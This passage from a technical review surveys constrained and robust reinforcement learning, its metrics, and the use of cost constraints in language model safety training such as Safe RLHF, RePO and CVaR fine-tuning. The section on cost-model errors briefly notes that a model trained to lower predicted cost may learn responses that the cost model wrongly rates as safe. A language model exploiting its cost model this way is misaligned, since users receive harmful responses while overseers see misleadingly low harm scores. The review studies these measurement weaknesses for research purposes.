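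The guarantee depends on coverage, the probability that a set built in this way contains the true model. If the set contains the true model, the true expected cost cannot be higher than the worst expected cost in the set. So if coverage is 95%, the true expected cost is no higher than the calculated worst case with a probability of at least 95%. This is the cost version of a result that Grand-Clément sets as an exercise.

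Suppose the designer sees disasters in 2.5% of test runs of Policy B. The table uses a standard (Wilson) confidence interval for the true rate.

| Test runs | Confidence level | Interval for the disaster rate | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.7–3.7% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.3–4.7% | 47 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 2.2–2.8% | 28 |

A higher confidence level makes the uncertainty set larger and the designer more cautious, while more data makes the set smaller. Even after 10,000 runs, a policy whose estimated cost is exactly 25 fails a robust limit of 25. The agent therefore has to leave a margin, which is wide when data is scarce and the designer has most reason to want it.

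Coverage is harder to achieve in larger problems because the set must contain the true probabilities for every state and action at once. If 100 independent estimates are each covered with 95% probability, the chance that all of them are covered is only 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 99.95% coverage for each estimate. Coverage is sufficient for the worst-case guarantee to hold, but not necessary. The policy may perform better under a true model outside the set than under the worst model inside it, so a set too small to ensure coverage may still work in practice.

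The choice of distance also matters. An $\ell_1$ radius of 0.02 lets the adversary move one percentage point of probability from the best next state to the worst. If the worst state is a disaster and the adversary can do this at each of 1,000 steps, the robot has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding it. The designer then faces Heger's problem again, unless the set excludes physically impossible transitions. A limit on the KL divergence from the estimate excludes them automatically, since it rules out any transition with an estimated probability of zero. However, it also rules out real dangers that never appeared in the data.

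### Why robust constraints break the usual methods

Adding a cost budget to a robust problem makes it much harder. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) formulates the task as minimising the worst-case value of one cost, $f(\pi)$, with limits on the worst-case values of other costs. If $h(\pi)$ is the largest worst-case excess over any of these limits, the task is to minimise $f(\pi)$ subject to $h(\pi)\le0$.

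A Lagrangian method would minimise $f(\pi)+\lambda h(\pi)$. Treating this sum as an ordinary Markov decision process requires a single model, as does the proof that the duality gap is zero. In a robust problem, $f$ and $h$ can have different worst models. For example, a slippery floor may be worst for speed and a grippy one worst for safety. The two terms then have no common occupancy measure, so the proof fails.

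Training can fail even with the right multiplier. Kitamura and colleagues construct a problem with two models in which the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel. The agent stops at a policy that is better than all nearby policies but far from the best. At $\gamma=0.99$, the Lagrangian there is at least 18.6 above its minimum, in a problem where no expected total cost can exceed 100.

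Their alternative, the epigraph method, introduces a target $y$ for the main cost and looks for the lowest target that some safe policy can meet:

$$\min y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\max\{f(\pi)-y,\ h(\pi)\}\le0.$$

The algorithm has two loops:

- The outer loop tries a target halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible. If the inner loop finds a policy that meets the target and all the limits, the target goes down. Otherwise it goes up. With a range of 0 to 100, twenty rounds narrow the target to within 0.0001.
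- The inner loop looks for the policy with the smallest maximum violation. At each update it finds which requirement the current policy violates most (or comes closest to violating) and follows the gradient of that requirement alone, so it never adds conflicting gradients.

The 2024 paper claimed that this was the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy in a robust constrained problem. An erratum now at the head of the paper acknowledges that this claim was wrong. The proof that the inner loop could not get stuck assumed that letting one side of a min-max problem mix its options would leave the value unchanged. In the erratum's counterexample, one side chooses $y$ to be $-1$ or $1$ to minimise $xy$, and the other then chooses $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ to maximise it. The result is always 1. If the first side may also choose values in between, it picks $y=0$, and the result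 is 0.

The 2026 paper, whose first author is the same, shows that the flaw cannot be repaired in general. It describes a problem with three states, two actions and two models, at $\gamma=0.9$. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505, but any small change to that policy makes its worst case higher still. An agent that starts there and takes small enough steps stays close to it indefinitely. The paper also proves that with several constraints, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy satisfies them all, and $(s,a)$-rectangular transitions do not help. (With one constraint this question is easy under rectangularity, because the robust Bellman equation gives the lowest worst-case cost.)

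Rewriting the problem in terms of a target is still correct, and so is the outer loop if another method can solve the inner problem. The 2024 experiments used small, randomly generated problems with five constraints and ten seeds. The epigraph method quickly found low-cost policies that satisfied the constraints, both with a list of five models and with a KL set. The Lagrangian method and a version that averaged its past policies each failed to find a safe policy in at least one setting. Designers can no longer cite a theorem in favour of the epigraph method, but these results are fair evidence that it is a useful heuristic on small problems.

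Kitamura and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that, for problems without constraints, gradient methods still find nearly optimal robust policies if each policy has only one worst transition model, or if one of its worst models gives the highest cost for every state and action at once. The second condition covers $(s,a)$-rectangular and $r$-rectangular sets. A designer can meet the first condition by penalizing the adversary for moving away from the estimated model. It is still unknown whether gradient methods find nearly optimal policies for sets that are rectangular only between states.

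### Training against an adversary

With a neural network and continuous states, an agent cannot solve the robust Bellman equation exactly, so many researchers train a second network to act as the adversary. In the 2017 method, the adversary applied forces to the robot. Training alternates between the agent and the adversary, holding one fixed while the other improves. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say the main difficulty is keeping the two evenly matched.

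The adversary's controls define the uncertainty set in practice. If the adversary can push the robot but cannot change the floor's friction, the agent gets no practice on slippery floors. The designer needs to choose these controls as carefully as they would choose a radius $\epsilon_s$, because an adversary with unlimited force could make every policy fail, and the agent would learn nothing.

A learned adversary may also miss the worst case. Suppose the true chance of a slip could be as high as 5%, but the adversary never finds conditions that raise it above 2.4%. Policy B then appears to have a worst expected cost of 24, within the budget of 25, when the real figure is 50. Training a new adversary from scratch against the final policy can reveal such a gap but cannot prove that none remains.

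Domain randomisation, which averages over varied simulators, gives weaker protection. If the chance of a slip is spread evenly between 0.5% and 4% across the simulators, B's average cost is 22.5 over all of them but 40 in the worst one.

Even an adversary that finds the exact worst model at every update does not guarantee a policy with low worst-case cost either. In the three-state counterexample from 2026, the agent trains against such an adversary and still stays near a policy whose worst-case cost is five times the lowest achievable.

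## Average-cost constraints in language model training

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new state is the text so far plus the latest token. These transitions are known, so an uncertainty set of transition models is unnecessary. The remaining uncertainty is about which prompts users will send, which response the model will produce, and how harmful that response is.

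*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) treats language model training as a CMDP with a limit on average cost. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses with higher predicted reward.

### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, workers often have to express one preference that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, and each worker has to decide which matters more. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of the two qualities, using an annotation method from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset paper. Workers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as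 violence, self-harm and privacy violation. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which response $y_w$ is more harmful than $y_l$, the cost model's training loss is

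$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful responses have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below zero.

Dai and colleagues' stated goal was a cost of at most zero for every prompt and every response, which is an almost-sure constraint. They replaced it with a limit $d$ on the average cost because it is not straightforward to guarantee the safety of every possible response with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason.

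A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward, as in the robot experiments, but the update applies to its logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+K\lambda_k(\hat J_C-d).$$

This keeps λ positive. The estimate $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores.

### The first results

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful responses to about half of their evaluation prompts. They trained it in three rounds, with budgets of 0, −3 and −3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added these prompts to the training data.

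Human judges labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, but 2.45% of the final model's. The final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, based on head-to-head comparisons. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 in place of the adjustable multiplier. Even the best penalties, 1 and 2, improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

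These are large improvements, but each round also used new prompts, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. The fall to 2.45% is evidence that the whole procedure works, but does not show how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

Several later methods kept the same limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images and uses the same multiplier update. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates a response, without changing the model's weights. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the limit on expected harmfulness the standard constrained RLHF objective.

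### What the average runs over

In Safe RLHF, the expected cost is an average over both prompts and responses. Suppose a model answers 90 prompts safely, at a cost of −1 each, and 10 harmfully, at a cost of +5 each. With a budget of zero,

$$\frac{90\times(-1)+10\times5}{100}=-0.4,$$

so the model passes while answering a tenth of the prompts harmfully.

In Safety Gym, a safe step had a cost of zero, so it could not offset an unsafe one. Here, safe responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Markov's inequality requires non-negative costs, so it can no longer turn a limit on the mean into a limit on the frequency of disasters. If safe responses have a cost of $-s$ and harmful ones a cost of $h$, limiting the mean to zero allows a harmful share of up to $s/(s+h)$. With a harmful cost of 5, this share is 17% if the safe cost is −1, but 67% if it is −10.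 The more negative the costs that the cost model assigns to safe responses, the more harmful ones the limit allows. A stricter limit of −3 would still allow 47% in the second case.

The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If 20 of the 100 prompts were the kind the model answers harmfully, its average cost would be 0.2 and it would fail. A designer could make it pass again by adding harmless prompts, without changing the model. Since Dai and colleagues changed the mix in every round, a budget of −3 in one round is not directly comparable with a budget of 0 in another.

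A model that gives a harmful response to each prompt one time in ten could have the same average of −0.4. Rarer lapses are hard to find. In each round, Safe RLHF went through the prompts three or four times and sampled two responses per prompt each time, for a total of six to eight responses to each prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance that none of those responses is harmful is more than 90%.

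### A penalty for each harmful response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average cost. In one experiment, the starting model's average cost was already within the limit, though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it any safer.

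Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with $\max(C,0)$, so safe responses no longer offset harmful ones. In the example above, the average of this new cost is $0.1\times5=0.5$, and it can reach zero only if the model never gives a harmful response. During training, RePO uses the reward for every response in a batch and adds a penalty only for those with a cost above zero. The penalty weight can only rise, as it did for the robots with a budget of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

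For two starting models, the table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
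| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost almost 7 points below zero, but the cost model scored 23% of its responses as harmful. This is direct evidence that safe responses offset harmful ones in practice.

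RePO's advantage on Llama could come partly from its much lower average cost, which a stricter limit on the average might also have achieved. The Alpaca result is more informative because the average costs were close (−13.85 and −12.50) while the harmful share fell from 9.4% to 3.9%.

Peng and colleagues describe their constraint as applying to every prompt, but they penalize each sampled response. The penalty therefore covers any harmful response that appears in training, whether the model answers that prompt harmfully often or only occasionally. However, training averages the penalty over samples, and the penalty's weight is capped. A response with a cost of 5 that occurs once in 1,000 samples adds only 0.005 to the average, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it.

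### High confidence in a low average

An average estimated from a limited number of prompts can also fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. If $\bar C$ is the mean cost of the model's responses to $n$ test prompts, and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the model passes only if

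$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta}\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\le d,$$

where $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution. Otherwise the algorithm returns no model. The probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds the budget is then at most δ, provided that the sample mean is normally distributed and users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

The guarantee covers only the average, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. In the example with 10 harmful responses out of 100, the standard deviation is 1.8. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 10%, the upper bound on the average is −0.36, and the model passes. More test data would only bring the bound closer to the average of −0.4.

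Training uses a more cautious limit, which adds a larger multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With 128 responses per batch, this formula would give our example a value of about 0.5, so training would push the model towards safer responses. The added margin helps against high-cost responses, but its size depends on the amount of data and the confidence level, not on how much harm the designer will accept.

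*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes high-probability bounds of this kind as protection against "worst-case outcomes". The bounds protect against an unrepresentative set of test prompts, but a response can be arbitrarily harmful without violating the guarantee.

The budget is also less meaningful in Chittepu and colleagues' method than in Safe RLHF. They train their cost model only on comparisons, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to place safe responses below zero. The loss depends only on differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged. A budget of zero therefore need not match the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

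In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a promised failure rate of at most δ = 10%, every returned model met the limit. Zero failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result only just supports the promise. All the candidates passed the final test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. With Llama3.2-3B, the method met budgets of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed those of −9 and −12, but each result comes from a single training run.

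### Training on the worst responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) aim to improve CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. Their algorithm generates one response to each prompt in a batch. It first trains on whole batches so that the model still learns from its successes, then gradually discards more of the better responses until it trains only on those with the lowest rewards.

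One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, GPT-2 had an average sentiment score of −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training, though results varied considerably across the three seeds. Risk-averse training also reduced toxicity on two other tasks. Chaudhary and colleagues selected the test cases by how negative or toxic the prompts were, so these results show better average behaviour on hard prompts, but not how often the model gives an unusually bad response to an ordinary prompt. The method also has no budget, so a designer cannot specify an acceptable level of harm.

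Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead calculate a CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt, then average across prompts. They say the earlier method does the same, but its published algorithm ranks responses to different prompts against each other. The table shows why this difference matters, using three hypothetical models that each give harmful responses 10% of the time. Safe responses cost −1 and harmful ones cost 5, except in the last column, where the cost model wrongly scores the harmful responses as safe.

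| Measure (budget of zero) | Always harmful on the same 10% of prompts | Harmful 10% of the time on every prompt | Cost model misses the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 90% upper bound on the average, 4,000 test prompts | −0.36 | −0.36 | −1 |
| Average of max(C, 0) (RePO) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CVaR at 10% over all prompts and responses | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| CVaR at 10% for each prompt, then averaged | −0.4 | 5 | −1 |

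Averaging CVaR over prompts detects occasional harmful responses to a prompt that the model usually answers safely. But if the model always answers certain prompts harmfully, safe responses to other prompts can still offset that harm in the average.

Liu and colleagues' results on a safety task suggest that focusing on the tail helps. They retrained the earlier method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at several tail fractions. Training on the worst 10% of responses gave an average cost of −8.48 over the worst 20%, compared with −5.57 after training on the worst 90%. It also gave a slightly lower average cost over the worst 80%. This task scored only harmlessness, so the figures do not show whether the model became less helpful. In the film review task, training on the worst 10% reduced sentiment over the worst 80% of responses from 0.89 to 0.79, but this difference was well within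 the variation between seeds.

Their own method gives the model the tail fraction as an input, so a user can choose its level of caution without retraining it. At tail fractions they left out of training, this single model almost matched models trained separately for each fraction. On the safety task, its average cost in the worst 20% was −8.54, compared with −8.58 for the specialised model.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole cost distribution. The trained model may not exceed any cost threshold more often than a reference model does (first-order stochastic dominance). Lower costs on safe responses therefore cannot compensate for more frequent harmful ones. In the reported experiments, responses were less harmful than with average-cost methods, and helpfulness was competitive. However, the standard is relative to the reference model, so if that model gives harmful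 responses 10% of the time, the trained model may do so too.

### Errors in the cost model

All five measures in the table fail when the cost model misses the harm. The cost models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF ranked 74–76% of response pairs correctly and classified 85–96% of individual responses correctly as safe or harmful. RePO used the first-round cost model, which had a classification accuracy of 95.6%. After RePO training on Alpaca, this cost model scored 3.9% of responses as harmful. Its error rate of 4.4% is higher than that, so the true share of harmful responses could be quite different.

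Training can make these errors more common, because a language model trained to lower its predicted cost may learn to produce responses that the cost model wrongly rates as safe. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for much of their evaluation. GPT-4 also ranked RePO as the safest method, so it is unlikely that the whole improvement came from such errors. But GPT-4 rated only 72% of the Alpaca responses as safe, compared with 96% for the cost model. The GPT-4 evaluation used mostly different prompts, so the gap may also reflect harder prompts.

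A robust approach would need a set of plausible cost models and a limit on the highest average cost under any of them. This would help where the models disagree, but not where they all make the same mistake.

### Evidence from developers

The published accounts cited in these papers give little detail about constraints in deployed assistants. Dai and colleagues cite technical reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that both companies used red-team prompts in RLHF. These prompts change which inputs the training average covers, but do not by themselves limit cost.

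Accounts of how Meta trained Llama 2 conflict. Dai and colleagues say that the method requires developers to set the weights between reward and cost by hand. Chittepu and colleagues say in one passage that the developers combined two reward models heuristically, and in another that the developers used the safety model as a constraint. None of these descriptions mentions a budget on expected cost or an automatically adjusted multiplier, so they do not establish that any deployed assistant was trained with an average-cost constraint. The experiments described here used models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

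## How average cost became the usual formulation after 2017

Researchers who propose limiting the tail of the cost distribution often describe average cost as the field's default. That description helps their argument, so it needs checking against surveys, software and published results.

### Before 2017

In 2015, safe reinforcement learning had no default measure of harm. In a survey that year, García and Fernández sorted the methods that change what an agent optimises into four groups. Worst-case methods guard against the worst outcome that chance could produce, as Heger's did, or against the worst plausible model of the environment, as robust Markov decision processes do. Risk-sensitive methods maximise an exponential utility or subtract a weighted measure of risk from the return. Constrained methods maximise the expected return within stated limits. The fourth group uses measures from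 finance, such as value at risk.

Even in the constrained group, few of the limits were on average cost. The group's constraints included a minimum expected return, a maximum variance of the return, a maximum probability of a low return, and a requirement that the agent be able to get back to where it started. One project at New York State's tax department used legal, business and resource constraints to plan tax collection.

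The survey's main comparison has ten entries that change the criterion. Only one of them, a 2006 paper by Geibel, limits an expected value, which García and Fernández describe as the expected return, not a separate cost. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on the probability of failure could also be counted, since that probability is the mean of a cost that occurs at most once. Only one of the ten had handled problems where both the states and the actions are continuous or numerous, and it limited the variance of the return.

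García and Fernández criticized every group of methods. They considered worst-case methods overly pessimistic. Constrained methods seemed a natural answer to safe exploration, but many were computationally intractable, and the threshold was hard to choose. They also thought a common benchmark would be hard to design, because methods with different safety objectives produce different safe policies.

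*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of its problems and lists six approaches to it. One is to replace expected reward with a criterion that better prevents rare catastrophes, for example by optimising worst-case performance, keeping the probability of very bad performance small, or penalising variance. According to the agenda, nobody had yet tested these criteria with deep neural networks, though doing so should be possible in principle for some of them.

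The other five approaches are to learn from demonstrations, explore in simulation, stay within a region known to be safe, rely on a trusted policy, and ask a human. The discussion of safe regions mentions methods that keep a separate safety function within its limits with high probability. It also suggests a link to H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that limits the effect of the worst disturbance. None of the six approaches is a limit on average cost.

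*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also called for a varied set of test environments in which careless agents would receive "extremely negative reward". Amodei later co-wrote the paper that introduced Safety Gym, which became the field's first standard set of environments. By default, however, an unsafe step in Safety Gym adds 1 to a cost that is separate from the reward.

### What Safety Gym argued for and what it measured

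In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed to "standardize constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration". They used "constrained RL" broadly, for any method that picks the best policy from a set of acceptable ones.

Besides the difficulty of choosing a penalty in advance, they gave several reasons:

- Safety engineers already express requirements as hazards that a system must avoid.
- Harm usually has a level below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. A budget can represent that level, whereas the usual methods for balancing several objectives have no equivalent.
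- A fixed penalty takes no account of limits that apply throughout training, even if it leads to a safe policy at the end.
- Constrained algorithms already worked with large neural networks.

These are good reasons to separate cost from reward and limit it, but not to choose the mean over any other measure. The engineering argument fits a ban on entering hazards at least as well as a limit on the average number of visits. The paper's abstract says that robots "should never cause injury" to people while exploring, which sounds more like an almost-sure constraint than an average. Even the evidence about neural networks includes Dalal and co-authors' work on a safety layer that corrects individual actions.

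Ray and colleagues called the CMDP "the de-facto standard" for describing acceptable policies in constrained reinforcement learning, and noted that researchers could extend it to chance constraints and CVaR. Their software reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard at each step, and the user decides what to limit and by how much.

Their evaluation protocol is narrower, with a single constraint on the expected episode cost, which combines all kinds of unsafe interaction. Hitting a vase counts the same as entering a hazard, and a step on which the robot does both counts once. Researchers who wanted results comparable with the published baselines had to use this constraint, even if the software allowed others.

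The protocol reports the average return, the average episode cost and the cost rate. Before it, researchers had no agreed way to compare safety during training. Achiam and colleagues had looked at curves of average cost and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes, while others had counted how often the agent entered an undesirable state. The cost rate is a count of this second kind, adjusted for the length of training.

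Ray and colleagues called their use of the cost rate "potentially controversial" but defended it. They argued that it counts every unsafe step, whereas a measure of budget violations would ignore unsafe steps within the budget. It also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, although they accepted that a bad start could have little effect on the average in a much longer run.

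They also admit that the cost rate can hide large swings in cost during training. The average episode cost of a finished policy has the same weakness. It is 25 for both Policy A and Policy B, so a benchmark that reports only these figures cannot show which of the two an algorithm has produced.

### A metric for long violations

The measure that Eckel and colleagues propose for training, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), is based on the longest unbroken violation. Let $D$ be the batch of episodes that the agent collects before an update. For each episode $\tau$, let $m_\tau$ be the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and $l_\tau$ the length of the episode. Then

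$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{MCC}_D].$$

In a 1,000-step episode, 25 separate unsafe steps score 0.001, 25 consecutive ones score 0.025, and one of Policy B's disasters scores 1. Eckel and colleagues calculate the metric separately for each third of training. They also apply CVaR to it, averaging only the highest tenth of the batch scores.

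One study tested five algorithms on Circle2D, a simple task in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden region. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost budget is 5. At the hardest level, CPO and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which limits a CVaR, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic's was 0.50, which means that in its worst batches the CVaR method violated the constraint continuously for about half an episode.

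The finished policies showed the opposite result, with an average cost of 0.01 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic and 8.28 for CPO, which was above the budget. On these results, a designer who trains in simulation would prefer the CVaR method, while one who trains on a real robot might prefer CPO.

EMCC can also mislead when read alone. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest late-training scores at three of the four levels because it took the shortest route through the forbidden region. Its finished policies at those levels had an average cost of 9 or slightly more, well over the budget, but nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give an EMCC of only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of average cost.

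The difference in batch size also biases the metric against CPO. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic collected one, and the highest of ten scores tends to exceed a single score. CPO still had the lower EMCC, which makes that result more convincing, but the bias could reverse a closer comparison. All these figures come from only three seeds per algorithm.

### Counting the formulations

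The best available count of formulations comes from the main table in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, which lists representative work on constrained methods. It has 46 entries, and one paper appears twice. The following table groups the entries by year and type of limit.

| Publication year | Average total cost | Other limits on expected cost | Joint chance constraint | Almost-sure constraint | All entries |
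|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2019–2021 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 2022–2023 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 46 |

Limits on average total cost make up 48% of the entries, more than any other category. The share rises to 65% if we include the other limits on expected cost, which apply to the number of visits to unsafe states or to the cost of each step.

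The dates suggest that average cost became the default later than 2017. CPO is the only average-cost entry before 2019, and all four entries from 2018 use other formulations. Average cost is then the formulation in 14 of the 20 entries from 2019 to 2021, but only 7 of the 18 from 2022 and 2023. Wachi and colleagues chose the entries by hand, and the numbers are small, so the later fall may reflect their selection. The rise is larger and harder to explain that way.

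Some classifications are also debatable. Wachi and colleagues list Dalal's safety layer as an almost-sure constraint, while Ray and colleagues describe it as limiting the expected cost in each state.

The table covers only part of safe reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues limited their survey to the constrained group from the 2015 classification, and they have no category for CVaR or robust methods. Chow's work on CVaR constraints and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic are both missing. Adding ten papers of these kinds would lower the share of average cost from 48% to 39%. The count supports a claim only about methods that limit a separate cost.

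The share of methods that limit average cost is much higher in shared software libraries. The survey records which methods are available in five such libraries: OmniSafe, SafePO, FSRL, OSRL and the code released with Safety Gym. Fifteen of the survey's 46 entries appear in at least one of them. Thirteen of these limit average total cost, and the other two are Sauté RL and a related method by the same researchers. None of the methods listed under joint chance constraints or stepwise almost-sure constraints appear in the libraries.

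Of the eight entries with the stricter requirement of an almost-sure limit on every step and a fixed threshold, at least six have public code from their authors. But a researcher who wants to compare several of these methods has to collect and adapt each one separately. Wachi and colleagues say it is easiest to start with an algorithm from a widely used library. Their count dates from 2024, and the libraries may have added other methods since.

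### What researchers report

A paper can limit average harm and still report what happens in the worst episodes. The table lists ten papers and benchmarks published between 2017 and 2026 and the main measures they use to judge safety.

| Work | Limit used in training | Main safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues (CPO), 2017 | Average | Average cost during training |
| Ray and colleagues (Safety Gym), 2019 | Average | Average cost, cost rate |
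| Stooke and colleagues (PID control), 2020 | Average | Average cost of each batch, total excess over budget |
| Yang and colleagues (Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic), 2021 | CVaR | Average cost, average of the worst tenth |
| Sootla and colleagues (Sauté RL), 2022 | Almost-sure | Costs of individual episodes, episodes over budget |
| Eckel and colleagues, 2024 | Average or CVaR | Average cost, average of the worst half, cost rate, EMCC |
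| *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, 2025 | CVaR | Average cost of the last ten episodes |
| Tomilin and colleagues (CRAX), 2026 | Average | Average cost over 128 episodes |
| Tangri and Calliess, 2026 | Chance constraint | Share of episodes over the threshold |
| Tetteh and Fleming, 2026 | Existing algorithms | Average cost, average of the worst tenth |

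The four works that introduce or benchmark average-cost training (CPO, Safety Gym, PID control and CRAX) all judge safety mainly by averages. Tail figures come from researchers who propose a different limit or check other people's methods. Evidence about an average-cost algorithm's worst episodes therefore tends to appear in other researchers' papers, where the algorithm is a baseline and may be less carefully tuned. This sample is small and includes several critics of averages, so it probably overstates how often researchers report tail results.

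The optimized-certainty-equivalents paper constrains CVaR, but its results table reports mean cost over the last ten episodes. One aim of its experiments was to check that a quantity learned in training matches the measured CVaR. Ten episodes are also too few to measure the worst 5%, which would be half an episode.

The main benchmarks are more uniform in how they measure safety. Eckel and colleagues describe Safety Gym, its successor Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and a benchmark for training on stored data. All four measure a trained policy's safety by its average cost, in some cases after rescaling. Safety Gym and GUARD also report the cost rate. Eckel and colleagues also list CVaR among the metrics in existing benchmarks, but don't specify which benchmarks use it.

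Reporting a tail average alongside the average cost can show how harm is distributed across episodes. In Eckel and colleagues' tests on a Safety-Gymnasium version of PointGoal1, CPO's average cost was 42.6, and the average over the worst half of episodes was 85.2. The second figure is exactly double the first, so all the cost came from half of the test episodes.

### How recent papers state the problem

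Nine papers from late 2025 and 2026 show some of the current usage. They are not a representative sample, so how each paper describes the usual formulation matters more than how many papers use each one.

Four of the nine papers limit average cost. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a method that learns from stored experience, defines cost as an expected discounted total. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy feasible if its expected cost is within the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) says that safety constraints are "usually expressed" as limits on expected total cost. It starts from this formulation but treats both the cost function and the budget as unknown.

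*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its limit on expected cost "standard" but states explicitly that this does not guarantee that every episode stays within budget. It proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm selects during training meets the limit on average. The high probability refers to the randomness of learning, so a selected policy could still have occasional disasters.

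The other five papers consider stricter or more flexible limits:

- Mestres and colleagues limit the probability of entering an unsafe state.
- *SteinGate* limits $\mathbb{E}[h(C)]$, where $h$ is a smooth function of the episode cost. If $h$ rises steeply from 0 to 1 near a threshold, this is close to a chance constraint.
- *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits CVaR during training and adds a separate verification step afterwards.
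- *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* presents CVaR as a possible replacement for expected cost.
- The optimized-certainty-equivalents paper also uses CVaR.

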